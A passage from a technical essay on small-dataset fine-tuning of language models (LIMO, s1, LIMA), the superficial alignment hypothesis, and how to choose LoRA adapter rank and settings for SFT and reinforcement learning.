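Early in 2025, two groups reported that about a thousand examples could be enough for reasoning as well. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 difficult mathematics problems with detailed solutions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The same starting model reached only 6.5% when trained on 100,000 examples from a less selective collection, and 50.2% when trained on another collection of 114,000.

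Muennighoff and colleagues selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They trained the same starting model on these questions, with reasoning traces from a Google model, and separately on the whole pool.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
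| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Using all the data took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7 and brought no clear benefit. However, the AIME has only 30 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

These results don't show that small datasets always suffice. The distilled R1 model of the same size as s1, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the best version of s1 scored 56.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match the R1 model's score. The two models scored almost the same on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

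Both small datasets were also used to train models that had already had a lot of training. Zhou and colleagues started from a base model, whereas Ye and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through Qwen's own post-training. Ye and colleagues repeated their training on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size whose pretraining data had less mathematics, and of lower quality. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. They conclude that a few examples can bring out reasoning when pretraining has already supplied the knowledge.

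*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) gives a more cautious reply. It accepts that much of what alignment changes is superficial and concentrated in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

Neither group reports the rank of its updates. By the capacity estimate, even reasoning datasets of this size fit in a very low-rank adapter. If each of LIMO's 817 examples filled the 16,384-token training limit, the dataset would have 13 million tokens, which a rank-3 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model could memorise.

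### A short program can produce a high-rank update

Part of this dispute comes from the word "superficial", which has no agreed definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one based on program length. Let $T_\delta$ stand for performing task $T$ at level $\delta$ or better. Its complexity, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that achieves this by using the model:

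$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{ \text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta \}$$

The program may contain training examples, adapter weights or a prompt, so the definition puts different ways of adapting a model on one scale. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one without it.

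Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper bound on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition also offers an answer to Raghavendra and colleagues. A task can have low complexity at a good level of performance and much higher complexity at the best level, so steady gains from more data don't refute the hypothesis. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a program length or a score that would count as superficial. They also found that reaching the best performance from a pretrained model typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes, while a post-trained model could reach it with a far shorter one. So by their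 measure, post-training can supply a good deal of information.

The definition shows why rank can't settle the question: an update can contain very little information and still have high rank. For example, a program could contain a script for full fine-tuning and LIMA's training data, which take up about 94 kilobytes when compressed to 1 bit per token. Running this program on the base model would produce the full LIMA update, which may have thousands of directions in every matrix.

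A weight update can also have low rank and contain a lot of information. A rank-64 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 175 million parameters and could store around 44 megabytes at 2 bits per parameter. Low rank limits how much information an update can contain, but the limit is so loose that we can infer almost nothing from it about a dataset of LIMA's size.

The effective rank of the full weights, which Wu and colleagues used to argue that post-training is superficial, is no better a guide. A random update that ruins the model also leaves this rank nearly unchanged. Assuming that an update consists of a low-rank useful part plus random noise, as *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) does, doesn't help either. The paper supports this assumption partly with an earlier finding that removing the weak directions of a trained weight matrix can improve a model, but it applies the finding to updates by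 wrongly treating truncation as linear. The weak directions of a sum of two matrices are generally not the weak directions of either, so the useful part of an update has to be tested separately.

Rank measurements can still help determine whether an adapter could reproduce most of a fine-tuning update. For example, a typical adapter could do so if full fine-tuning on LIMA gave a 90% energy rank below 64. But the model might have learned either a new format or a new skill through an update of that rank.

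### Choosing an adapter

An alignment run with about a thousand examples doesn't need a high rank for storage capacity. Ranks of 8 to 32 provide far more capacity than the estimated requirement. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests on 5,000 examples, validation loss at rank 8 was at most 0.01 nats higher than at rank 64.

Other settings probably matter more in such a short run. Thinking Machines recommends adapters on all layers, especially the MLP matrices, even for small datasets. Its preliminary evidence suggests a learning rate about 15 times that of full fine-tuning for runs of up to roughly 100 steps, compared with 10 times for longer ones. One reason for the higher rate in short runs is that the adapter learns slowly at first, because one of its two matrices starts at zero.

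The best number of passes over the data is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss got worse after about two passes, with no gain in graded answer quality, and that adding fresh examples didn't raise this limit. Zhou and colleagues preferred models trained for five to ten passes. The studies differ in their models, data and learning rates, so it makes sense to save several checkpoints and grade their answers, as Zhou and colleagues did.

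With around a billion tokens of SFT data, an adapter's rank could become a limit, since a rank-64 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model could memorise only about a third of those tokens. The model doesn't have to memorise everything, so rank 64 may be enough for chat. It is riskier for code and mathematics, where adapters have performed worst relative to full fine-tuning. It would be sensible to train adapters of rank 64 and 256 alongside full fine-tuning on part of the data, with a separate learning rate for each, and see whether the gaps between the adapters and full fine-tuning grow. An adapter needs slightly more than two-thirds as much computation per pass as full fine-tuning, so a small gap may be acceptable.

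Reinforcement learning needs a separate choice of rank, even in a very large run. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters learned mathematics as well as full fine-tuning when a program scored the answers. Its explanation is that each attempt ends in a single score and so provides only about 1 bit, however many tokens the attempt contains. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each came to 320,000 bits, less than half of LIMA's 750,000. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts, would have received 5.3 million bits, which just fits in a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model. The argument covers only policy gradient algorithms, the family used in these runs, and other methods could learn more from each attempt.

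The full updates from reinforcement learning are far from rank 1. Altaf cites measurements by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) that put the rank of updates from reinforcement learning and preference tuning at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. These measurements simply count directions, and pure noise gives about 99.6% by the same count.
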